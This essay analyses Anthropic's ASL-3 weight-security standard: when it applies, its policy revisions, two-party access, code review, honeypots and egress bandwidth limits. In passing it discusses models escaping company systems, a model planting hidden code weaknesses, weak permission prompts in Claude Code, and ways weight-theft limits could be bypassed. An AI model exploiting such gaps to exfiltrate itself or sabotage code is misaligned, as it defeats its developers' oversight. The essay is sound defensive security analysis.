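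The reply is right that the list of attackers is clearer, which matters because the rest of the argument depends on that list. But the list helps outsiders only if someone independent can check whether Anthropic would stop those attackers. Other readers had concerns about this too. One asked why the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision when the board or the Trust would be more independent. The same reader called the references to existing security frameworks a "grab bag" and questioned why SOC 2 appeared beside the more demanding NIST 800-53.

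An Anthropic employee answered the call for outside audits by saying that no third party could currently perform one, and cited METR's statements about the limits of its work. Stein-Perlman replied that METR had wanted to try auditing but had lacked the access to do it properly, and that auditors could examine security as well as models. A METR employee then wrote that METR did have limited capacity, but that it was limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information.

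Anthropic's answer is more persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities, which were a new field in 2024, than for security. Outside firms had long been auditing companies' security and attacking their systems under contract. Anthropic expected to use independent testers under version 2.0, so it could have committed to an outside audit of its security before declaring that it met the standard.

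## Deciding when the standard applies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL-3 Security Standard applies to a model that reaches certain Capability Thresholds or that Anthropic cannot show to be well below them. Anthropic tests for this with a quick comparison and, if necessary, a full investigation.

### The preliminary assessment

Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. Either of two conditions is enough:

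- The model does better on automated tests in risky fields, by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would explain. Twice the computing power combined with methods twice as efficient would roughly qualify.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques have accumulated. Anthropic counts calendar months because it has no good way to measure how much these techniques add.

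If neither condition holds, the model needs no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer can order it anyway. The check covers existing models as well as new ones, since better techniques can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.

In version 2.0 Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the right size. Anthropic was candid about this reason, but the change makes the early warning depend more on the company's judgement.

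### The comprehensive assessment

In the second round, Anthropic tries to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold unless there are surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. Anthropic has to do four things:

- Map the most likely and most damaging ways someone could misuse the model, and argue that it has not overlooked a serious one.
- Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a poor score is not the fault of the test.
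- Try to get dangerous help from the model with the resources a real attacker would have, such as fine-tuning and expert prompting.
- Forecast, informally, how much the results might improve before the next full round.

Anthropic also leaves some safety margin in case someone steals the model in the months after testing and improves it enough to cross a threshold. It concedes that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

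CBRN-3 is the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. To judge whether a model has reached it, Anthropic asks how much further attackers with money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge, would get with full access to the model than with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic keeps a list of the specific abilities that worry it, but considers the list sensitive and does not publish it.

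The public definition of CBRN-3 has two wordings. The policy's main text refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helped with only one of these steps would fit the appendix's wording more easily.

Anthropic aims to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. Staff collect the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it shows the model is far enough below the thresholds. If so, the model stays under ASL-2. Otherwise, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which means applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model does not need ASL-4.

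This rule puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company expected there might be a long period when it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. If the standard applied only after danger was proven, the model weights would have weaker protection throughout that period. The rule's weakness is that Anthropic also decides how much evidence is enough to clear a model.

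### When the security is not ready

If a model turns out to need ASL-3 before Anthropic has the safeguards in place, the company must act "promptly" to reduce the risk, though the policy doesn't specify a number of days. It must also notify a relevant part of the US government that the model needs more than ASL-2.

Besides isolating the weights, Anthropic could block some of the model's answers, send questions on certain subjects to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. It promises to choose the safe enough option that changes least for customers. If these measures do not limit misuse enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model until it meets the Deployment Standard. The last resort for security is still to delete the weights, which Anthropic (2023) had promised only to consider.

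Anthropic also may not train another model of equal or greater capability until the company meets the Security Standard. If model A needs ASL-3 security while Anthropic is already training model B, the company must track B's capabilities during pretraining, the long first phase of training, and compare them with A's. Once B matches A in effective compute, Anthropic must stop training it until the standard is in place and the company has established that the standard is sufficient for B. Work on weaker models can continue.

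The 2023 rule applied earlier, because Anthropic had promised to have the security measures ready before it trained any ASL-3 model. Under version 2.2, the requirement applies to a model that already needs the standard, so the first such model could exist before the standard was ready, protected only by interim measures. The difference matters for the days before 14 May 2025, when Anthropic may already have held the weights of Claude Opus 4 and had not yet narrowed the standard.

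### Research thresholds and version 2.1

A model can need ASL-3 security either because it has dangerous weapons knowledge or because it can do AI research. In 2023 the second criterion was a model's ability to act on its own, which Anthropic measured by whether it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. It made the ability a checkpoint instead, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

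A model below the checkpoint needs no further testing for the research thresholds. Anthropic aims to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or to be close to meeting it, by the time a model reaches the checkpoint, but reaching the checkpoint does not trigger the standard.

Version 2.0 had a single research threshold, which a model could reach by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, split this into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It also added CBRN-4, the threshold for helping states' weapons programmes.

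| Ability | Security level in version 2.0 | Security level in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating entry-level research (AI R&D-4) | At least ASL-3, with a higher level expected | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speeding up AI progress (AI R&D-5) | At least ASL-3, with a higher level expected "especially" here | At least ASL-4, with a higher level possible |
| Helping a state's weapons programme (CBRN-4) | No threshold | ASL-4 expected |

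The split kept ASL-3 as the binding minimum for automating entry-level research but removed a warning that stronger security would probably be necessary. In version 2.0, Anthropic had written that it expected to need security against theft by states once a model reached the research threshold by either route. From March 2025 it kept that expectation only for AI R&D-5, even though a state might well want a model that can do the work of Anthropic's junior researchers.

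Anthropic had always described the 2024 requirements as unfinished, and the new text was stricter in two respects. The minimum for AI R&D-5 rose by one level. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic committed to writing a case about the risk of models pursuing their own aims, where previously it had only expected to need one. The changelog for version 2.1 mentions the split and the "additional detail" about safeguards, but not that Anthropic had dropped the expectation of stronger security for AI R&D-4.

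Anthropic set the AI R&D-5 threshold by estimating the usual pace of progress. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since about 2018, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. It informally guessed that improvements made after training contributed another factor of 3. The product is about 35 a year. The threshold is two years of that progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

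A model reaches the CBRN-4 threshold if it enables a team of biologists with the skills of new PhD graduates to come close to what a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team can do. Anthropic needed such a threshold for its ASL-4 check and published this one 52 days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

### From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its most recent model before the Claude 4 generation, was far enough below CBRN-3 to remain under ASL-2. But the model had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons, which are tests that stand in for parts of the real work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold.

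After that launch, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not tests had shown the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they became mandatory, and it expected to learn from running them. This was sensible for security, since new controls take time to build and a test result can arrive within weeks.

That next model was Claude Opus 4. It clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and was better at using tools and doing multi-step work. Its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was also more worrying, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved more modestly and did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic could therefore rule out the need for ASL-3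 for Sonnet 4, but not for Opus 4.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). This comparison does not show how far Opus 4 was from CBRN-3, which Anthropic said it was still trying to determine.

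### "Precautionary" and "provisional"

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it called the use of ASL-3 a "precautionary and provisional action". "Precautionary" meant that the company had not established that the model was over the threshold. The word could make the action sound optional, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* encourages that reading by stressing that the policy allows a higher standard than the company is sure it needs.

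Anthropic chose to prepare the protections early, but it had to apply them to Opus 4 once it had concluded that it could not clearly rule out the risk. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that its policy requires stronger protections when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. It could have avoided the requirement only by making that determination for Opus 4 or by holding back the model's release and taking interim measures.

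"Provisional" meant that Anthropic could reverse the decision. The company said it would keep studying the model and might return it to ASL-2 if the model proved to be below the threshold. Anthropic could then switch off the new measures, including those protecting the weights.

Anthropic does not appear to have settled the question in public. Its log of policy updates contains no final decision on Opus 4 up to 26 May 2026. According to an outside summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement from February 2026, models by then had enough biological knowledge to pass the readily available tests, but the evidence was too thin to make a strong public case that the risk was high. This "zone of ambiguity", as Anthropic called it, might make a clear answer hard to reach.

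Anthropic kept the protections while that uncertainty lasted. As GovAI noted, Version 3.0 committed the company to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains that commitment, but it uses the safety levels only to describe present safeguards and no longer to define what future models will need.

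A similar difficulty arose with the AI R&D-4 threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on those judgements alone. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, it would have had to produce the written case about misaligned aims, but not to strengthen protection for the weights, because ASL-3 security was already in force.

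### The dropped promise to define ASL-4

On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This meant describing the capabilities that would require ASL-4, and writing tests to give early warning of them, before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic was now releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, and the article objected that the current policy did not define ASL-4.

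An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is correct, since CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 both fit the description. The reporter replied that the original promise also covered detailed warning tests, which the policy still lacked.

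The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 is only partly right. In version 2.0, Anthropic still committed to adding the ASL-4 thresholds and testing a model against them before deploying it under ASL-3. It explicitly withdrew the commitment in the version 2.1 changelog. Under the heading "Iterative Commitment", Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models (N stands for any level). It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive neatly grouped by level, so it would instead review all its thresholds at each upgrade.

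Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change more than seven weeks before the release, but not prominently. In its website summary of version 2.1, Anthropic calls the updates "minor" and announces the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced. Obsolete amended its article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, discussed the change. A reader also asked Obsolete to clarify that the changelog contained the entry. "Quietly" fairly describes the web page, but anyone who read the policy to the end could have found the change.

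A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had never found that Opus 4 exceeded the ASL-3 threshold. That defence is weak under the 2023 wording, because the promise took effect when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, which Anthropic had designed to be triggered before a model became dangerous. A better defence is that the promise was no longer in force, because Anthropic had amended the policy through its own procedure.

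The spokesperson also relied on that procedure, citing the need for board approval to reject the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time. The reporter replied that Anthropic had designed the procedure itself and that nobody outside the company could enforce the result.

The loss of the warning tests matters more than the missing label. If a company writes its tests before it has a powerful model, it cannot adjust them to suit that model's results. Anthropic argues that it needs flexibility because tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It had stopped specifying its ASL-3 tests in the policy for the same reason. It could have addressed both concerns by publishing a first set of ASL-4 tests before training and explaining any later changes.

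## Controlling who and what can reach the weights

To implement the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic first worked out how someone might steal the weights, then chose controls to block each route. The control closest to the weights requires employees to get a second person's approval before accessing them.

### Six attack vectors

A theft has three phases. The attacker gets into the company's systems, moves through them towards the weights, and copies the weights out. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic identified six routes of attack across these phases.

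| Phase | Attack vector | Examples | Controls that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Employee devices | Malware hidden in a file; a password stolen by phishing; a stolen laptop | Approved software only; physical security keys |
| Getting in | Supply chain | A tampered software library or development tool; an attack on a cloud provider | Signed and reviewed code changes |
| Getting in | Physical attacks | A break-in to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment; coercing an employee | Office security; two-party control |
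| Getting in | Cloud systems | Attacks on internet-facing servers; mistakes in cloud settings | Security review of infrastructure changes |
| Moving through systems | Privilege escalation | Turning limited access into access to the weights | Two-party control; honeypots |
| Copying the weights out | Exfiltration | Sending files over the network, or through a hacked device or an outside service | Limits on how fast data can leave |

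One theft could use several of these routes. A criminal group might trick an employee into giving away a password, find that the account can't open the weights, try to widen the account's permissions, and then try to send the files out over the network. Controls at every step give Anthropic several chances to stop the group.

Anthropic consulted outside partners to check that the list was complete, and ran simulated attacks to find controls it had overlooked. It was still using the same six categories in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. By August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also had to deal with its own models breaking out of its systems and with people misusing AI models to break in. Some of the same controls help against a model, but requiring people to ask a colleague for access doesn't stop a program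 that already has access.

### How a request works

Suppose an engineer needs to examine a file of weights that won't load properly. Under the two-party control that Anthropic described in May 2025, the request goes through four steps:

1. The engineer proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy by stealing a password.
2. The engineer gives a reason for needing access.
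3. A second person considers the request and approves it at the time, so the engineer can't rely on an old approval.
4. The engineer gets access for a limited period. When the time runs out, the system withdraws the permission automatically.

In its 2024 plan, Anthropic added that temporary access should include only the permissions the work requires. For example, an engineer who only needs to read a file would not be able to move it.

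The main benefit is that one stolen account is no longer enough to reach the weights. Someone who has only the engineer's password can't get past the first step. A fake login page doesn't help much either, because the keys are tied to particular web addresses, as Anthropic explained in its February 2026 Risk Report. An intruder who has taken over the engineer's laptop might be able to submit a request, but a colleague would still have to approve it and could ask the engineer about it.

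Because access also expires automatically, fewer accounts can reach the weights at any moment, and the security team has fewer to watch. Without this limit, an attacker could look for someone who had worked with the weights a year earlier and still had access. Anthropic claimed only that the system makes the theft of one account "less likely" to expose the weights. Two dishonest employees, or an attacker who controls two suitable accounts, could still defeat it.

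### From the 2023 proposal to the 2025 system

Anthropic had been recommending two-party controls since July 2023. *Frontier Model Security* noted that manufacturers, food producers, medical companies and financial firms already required more than one person to review important steps. It added that large technology companies used the same pattern against the most advanced attackers and against insiders, and that even a young AI company without their resources could adopt it. Anthropic said it was already implementing these controls itself.

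Two months later, the first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to require a second person's approval, but left out the details. The non-binding plan of October 2024 gave those details, but by then the policy itself no longer required the approval.

Anthropic's May 2025 report lists two-party control among the key enhancements it had made for ASL-3, but also refers to its "continued use", which suggests that at least part of the system was older. This would fit Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that many of its planned controls were already in place. It is unclear from the report how much of the system was new.

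The 2025 description covers employees who need access to model weights, a narrower scope than Anthropic recommended in 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic said the control applied to weights "and other sensitive resources" but did not name those resources.

### What two-party control depends on

The second person has to pay attention, and an approver who sees almost only honest requests can get used to saying yes. Anthropic has seen this happen with its coding tool, Claude Code, which usually asks an employee before running a command that the employee has not already allowed. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that these checks seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because employees so rarely came across anything malicious. Approvers may well take more care over requests for model weights, since the stakes are obvious, but a record of harmless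 requests could make them less careful too.

The control also needs to have few exceptions. Companies often exempt a person or a system from a security rule because an urgent repair can't wait or an old program can't work under the new rule. Each exemption may be reasonable, but an attacker needs only one that leads to the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It also wanted to better measure whether staff were closing exceptions on time. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any affected two-party control.

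Almost a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It later listed among the results a reduction in "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing model weights or customer data. Anthropic did not separate the two kinds of system, so the reduction may have involved either or both. If it involved the weights, some accounts had kept the permanent access that two-party control is supposed to remove. Version 2.2 of the policy includes people with persistent access to systems that process weights in its definition of a sophisticated insider, so it also allowed for this possibility.

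People cannot approve every operation that automated accounts perform on the weights. Server software uses the weights whenever a customer asks Claude a question, and training software reads and changes them for long periods. Anthropic therefore has to protect these programs in other ways, such as controlling who can change their code, because a person who can alter a program that uses the weights may gain some of its access. For this reason, Anthropic's 2024 plan paired multi-party approval with mandatory review of production code, the code that runs its live systems.

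As part of the 2026 effort, Anthropic also began requiring its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. One reason it gave for the effort was the growing use of AI agents, which were operating at a scale that its traditional methods of controlling and monitoring access were not designed for. An agent can use its permissions continuously, and a human approver can't examine everything it does.

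Some of the software runs on other companies' computers. In May 2025, Anthropic required these partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person and approval for access to model deployments. Anthropic's task has become harder as it has added computing capacity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of that report, Anthropic warned that its new capacity came from providers at different stages of developing their security.

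### Approved software only

Binary allowlisting is Anthropic's main published control against malware on employees' devices. It lets a binary, which is a program in the form a computer runs, run only if the company has approved it. Traditional antivirus software instead looks for programs it recognises as harmful and lets most others run. Allowlisting may therefore protect an employee who opens an infected attachment even if no antivirus company has seen the malware before.

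Anthropic promised in 2023 to let only approved programs run, and planned in 2024 to manage this rule centrally and keep detailed logs. By May 2025 it was using this allowlisting alongside software that watches devices for suspicious behaviour. It said that together they block "less sophisticated malware", which is a fairly modest claim. An attacker might instead exploit a flaw in an approved program, or tamper with a program before Anthropic approves it.

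### Reviewing changes to code

Tampering of that kind is a supply-chain attack, and Anthropic defends against it partly with stricter rules for changing code. The rules in its May 2025 report cover code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. A repository is a shared store that records every change as a "commit".

Developers must sign each commit with a secret key, which lets other computers check that the change came from the holder of that key. In 2023, Anthropic promised signature checks for finished programs. Signed commits extend the record back to individual changes, so an investigator who finds a harmful line of code has a better chance of tracing its origin. A change with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because a developer can make a mistake and a thief can steal a key.

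For that reason, some changes need additional reviews, and Anthropic has made particular teams responsible for the most critical parts of the code. This is similar to two-party control, except that the second person checks a change to the system instead of an access request.

Extra reviews take time, and Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For example, if an engineer makes a small update to a change that a reviewer has already approved, Claude looks at the update so the reviewer doesn't have to start again. Anthropic said the new rules improved security without significantly slowing its engineers, but it gave no measurements.

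By February 2026, Anthropic had described the division of work in more detail. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws, and differences between what a change is meant to do and what it does. Where appropriate, automated tests confirm that new infrastructure code hasn't broken a security rule, for example by letting two computers communicate when they shouldn't. Claude's checks mainly cover infrastructure code, because researchers add their own code to the main codebase less consistently.

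Using Claude to review code is reasonable as long as people still review the important changes. An AI reviewer can read every line of a dull update that a busy engineer might skim. However, if Claude also wrote the code, it may miss the same flaw when reviewing it. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 considered the risk that a model might plant hidden weaknesses in code to help future models with harmful aims. Human reviewers guard against that risk only if they don't treat Claude's approval as a substitute for their own.

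### Honeypots

Honeypots are decoys that help catch an intruder who has already got in and is looking for a way to the weights. An alarm from a decoy is much less likely to be false than, for example, an alarm about an employee logging in at an unusual hour. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic also hoped to learn about attackers' methods by making the decoys realistic.

Anthropic confirmed in May 2025 that it uses honeypots, but did not say whether they include the fake model weights it had planned. It has a good reason not to say, because a decoy stops working once attackers can recognise it. Honeypots don't help against an intruder who can go straight to the real weights.

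### "More than 100" controls

These measures are part of a much larger set. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic refers to "more than 100 new controls". In the accompanying announcement, it mentions "more than 100 different security controls" without calling them all new. The announcement's figure could therefore include older measures and overstate how much work the company did for ASL-3.

Anthropic explained four controls in some detail: two-party control, allowlisting, change management and limits on outgoing data. It named roughly 30 others in a few words each, such as managing office guests, destroying old storage media securely and scanning outside software for known flaws. In total, it has publicly named about a third of the controls.

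Even that fraction is uncertain. Some of the named measures, including security keys and device authorisation, resemble requirements that already applied under ASL-2, so the named measures may not all be among the new controls. Anthropic also did not explain how it counted controls, so signed commits, additional reviews and team ownership could count as three or as one.

In the announcement, Anthropic described two-party control, change management and allowlisting as best practices that other security-conscious organisations had already established. This makes it more plausible that they work. It also means their strength depends mostly on how thoroughly Anthropic applies them, which readers can't judge from a list of names.

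Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten "notable" controls, including two-party control and allowlisting. Others require accounts with special cloud privileges to log in again every hour, block attempts to write weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, and reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. These controls back up two-party control by making a stolen login harder to use.

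Anthropic withheld part of a footnote about two-party control from that report, citing public safety. The August 2026 report listed the same ten controls, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which. Withholding a known weakness makes sense while attackers could still exploit it, but the caveats would be more informative to outside readers than the list, because they might show where a control does not apply.

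The number of controls is a poor measure of security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link" and requires getting many small things right. As of October 2026, it aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can replace individual controls in the meantime but promises to keep the protections at least as robust.

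## Limiting how fast data can leave

Egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. If a thief reaches the weights despite two-party control, the limits are meant to make copying a model out take long enough for someone to notice and stop it.

In May 2025 Anthropic called this limit a "more unique, experimental control". Anthropic's October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 security controls did not include it.

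### Using the size of the weights

Model weights are very large, while the text a model sends to its users is small. A company can therefore, in principle, limit outbound traffic to a rate that is fast enough for the text but too slow for stealing the weights. Such a limit does little to protect most other secrets, because a password or a page of source code is small enough to leave over almost any connection in a moment.

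Ryan Greenblatt's LessWrong post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) set out this argument at length, though Greenblatt thought many people had come up with the idea independently. In the best case, attackers who had taken over every server running the model still could not get the weights out over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

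A cap on outgoing data is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on how the thief got in. Approved-software lists and code reviews each work against particular kinds of attack, which Anthropic has to anticipate.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy a model is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

The 8 is there because people measure files in bytes and network speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits. The control works if copying takes longer than Anthropic needs to detect the theft and stop it.

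Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. In February 2026 it referred to "multi-terabyte model weights" without saying which models. The table uses a hypothetical model of 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes) and, for comparison, a copy a quarter of that size.

| Rate available to the thief | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
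| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 35 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

Whether any of these times is long enough depends on how quickly the company detects and stops the theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that a limit under which someone could steal a model in 10 hours would clearly not be sufficient. Stealing a 2-terabyte model in that time would take about 440 megabits per second. Ten hours would be plenty if software detected and blocked the transfer within minutes, but not if an alarm went off on a Friday night and nobody looked at it until Monday.

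*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from Anthropic, divides thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team a chance to stop it. A slow one takes months or years, and by the end the stolen model may no longer be worth much. The first row of the table is a fast theft and the last is an intermediate one. None of the rates in the table would make the theft slow, so Anthropic would still have to detect the theft and stop it.

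### Why the limit cannot be very low

Anthropic can't simply choose the bottom row, because its customers' answers have to leave through the same boundary. Suppose a service sends out a million tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token. It needs 4 million bytes, or 32 megabits, per second, and any lower limit would delay or block customers' answers.

The real limit would have to be somewhat higher, since traffic varies during the day. But a thief who used the whole channel would cut off the customers, and people would soon notice. If the thief could take only a tenth of the 32 megabits per second without attracting attention, copying 2 terabytes would take 58 days instead of 5.8.

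If the limit is set as low as the service can tolerate, the number of days needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the amount of data the service sends out each day. A popular model is therefore harder to protect this way than an unpopular one of the same size. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model whose service sends out about a terabyte a day. A thief who used the entire outbound allowance would need about one day to copy it.

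Small models are harder still to protect this way, because they have less to copy and are often cheap enough for a company to use heavily. Greenblatt's case, by contrast, assumed that a developer's best model is very large. He expected such a model to handle at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer than in training. If customers wanted far more output than that, he argued, the company would do better to spend more on training a better model. Under a common training recipe of the time, which used 20 training tokens per weight, the model's total output and its weights might then be of similar size.

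The argument works much better at the low end of that wide range. At the high end, a model would handle 2,000 tokens for each of its weights. Most would be input that never has to leave, but the output could still be far more data than the weights.

Greenblatt put the chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building at about 25 percent, and the chance that they would be a useful line of defence at about 60 percent. Greenblatt is not a security expert, and stressed that the answer depended on figures that only AI companies have. Greenblatt later commented on the post that the strategy seemed somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models. The same trend also partly helps the strategy, since newer models do much of their work in long chains of reasoning that need not be sent to users. Anthropic has sent customers summaries of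 this reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, according to ai.rud.is. The summaries are meant to make the model harder to imitate, but sending less output also allows a lower upload limit.

Compression similarly makes defense harder. A thief may not need all the detail in a file of weights, since a smaller version that performs slightly worse could still be dangerous. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size cuts every copying time to a quarter, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Anthropic therefore has to base its limits on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the original file.

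### Lowering the floor

Compression can also help the defender, because text is usually easier to compress than weights. Greenblatt proposed placing a weaker model outside the protected data centre to predict what the stronger model will write. The data centre then needs to send very little except where the two models differ. The weaker model should be one that would do little harm if stolen.

In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger compressed the output of some fairly weak open models to less than 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, the service in the example above would need 1 megabit per second instead of 32, and copying 2 terabytes through that channel would take about six months, which would make an intermediate theft a slow one. Greenblatt had hoped for a tenth of a bit per token, but the experiment suggested this was unlikely without further work, such as training the stronger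 model to be more predictable.

The difference matters at a large scale. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. The books would total 10 terabytes at 0.1 bits per token and 100 terabytes, the same size as the weights, at 1 bit per token.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* extends the idea by suggesting stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable models would never write to customers directly. They would only answer questions from a less capable model, within a fixed allowance of bits, and the less capable model would write the full reply. This would be a different kind of service from the one Anthropic sells, and it would be worthwhile only if it preserved enough of the more capable model's quality.

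Rinberg and colleagues leave the rate limit unchanged and try to reduce the share of traffic that a thief could use to carry stolen data. In their system, separate, better protected machines check whether outgoing text is what the model would have produced. They tested it on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one of the larger models, it cut that share to less than half a percent, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The models were small by commercial standards, but the result suggests that a rate limit combined with a check on the traffic protects much better than either does alone.

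### Covering every way out

The rate in the formula is the total across all the connections a thief could use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, points out that rate limits work only if they apply to every output connection of every place that stores the weights. One forgotten backup on a fast network would let a thief bypass them.

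This condition is hard for Anthropic to meet because its models also run on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's May 2025 list of the controls that these partners must have does not include limits on outgoing data, though the list may not be complete.

Some large transfers are legitimate. Anthropic has to make backups and deliver new models to where they will run, and at 10 megabits per second each 2-terabyte copy would take more than two weeks. It presumably needs faster routes for this work, protected by other safeguards. Researchers may also want to download the results of large tests. Greenblatt suggested putting the computers they use for analysis in a neighbouring data centre under similar protection.

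*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, recommends much the same. Systems that need a lot of data should sit inside the protected area with the weights, so that only finished results cross the boundary. The standard also recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, because a physical cap still holds if an attacker gets around the monitoring software. It states that this approach assumes models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it requires other controls where they aren't.

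*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies weight theft from the attacker's side, and still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. It also recommends setting limits inside the company's network and physically separating the servers that hold the weights from those that assemble the final output for users.

Greenblatt acknowledged two gaps that even a perfect network limit would leave. Someone could carry the weights out of the building on a storage device, which is a matter for physical security. An intruder could also misuse the model without copying it. That would be serious, but Anthropic could end it by removing the intruder.

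### From preliminary controls to default blocking

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 Security Standard, it described its egress controls as "preliminary". It did not publish the limits or say which environments they covered. Anthropic reported that it now understood its own traffic better, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and by which routes before they could restrict it. It said this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Security systems could also block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use.

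Anthropic expected "over time" to reach limits low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. The wording implies that the limits were not yet that low on 22 May 2025. The control would have helped then against a careless thief who set off an alarm, but Anthropic did not claim that it would reliably stop a patient one.

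By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary". It listed egress controls first among its ten notable measures and said they made large-scale theft of weights "more time-consuming and detectable". That is still a weaker claim than "very difficult", and almost any limit would satisfy it. Anthropic kept egress controls on its list in August 2026, but they may be one of the six measures whose caveats the company withheld.

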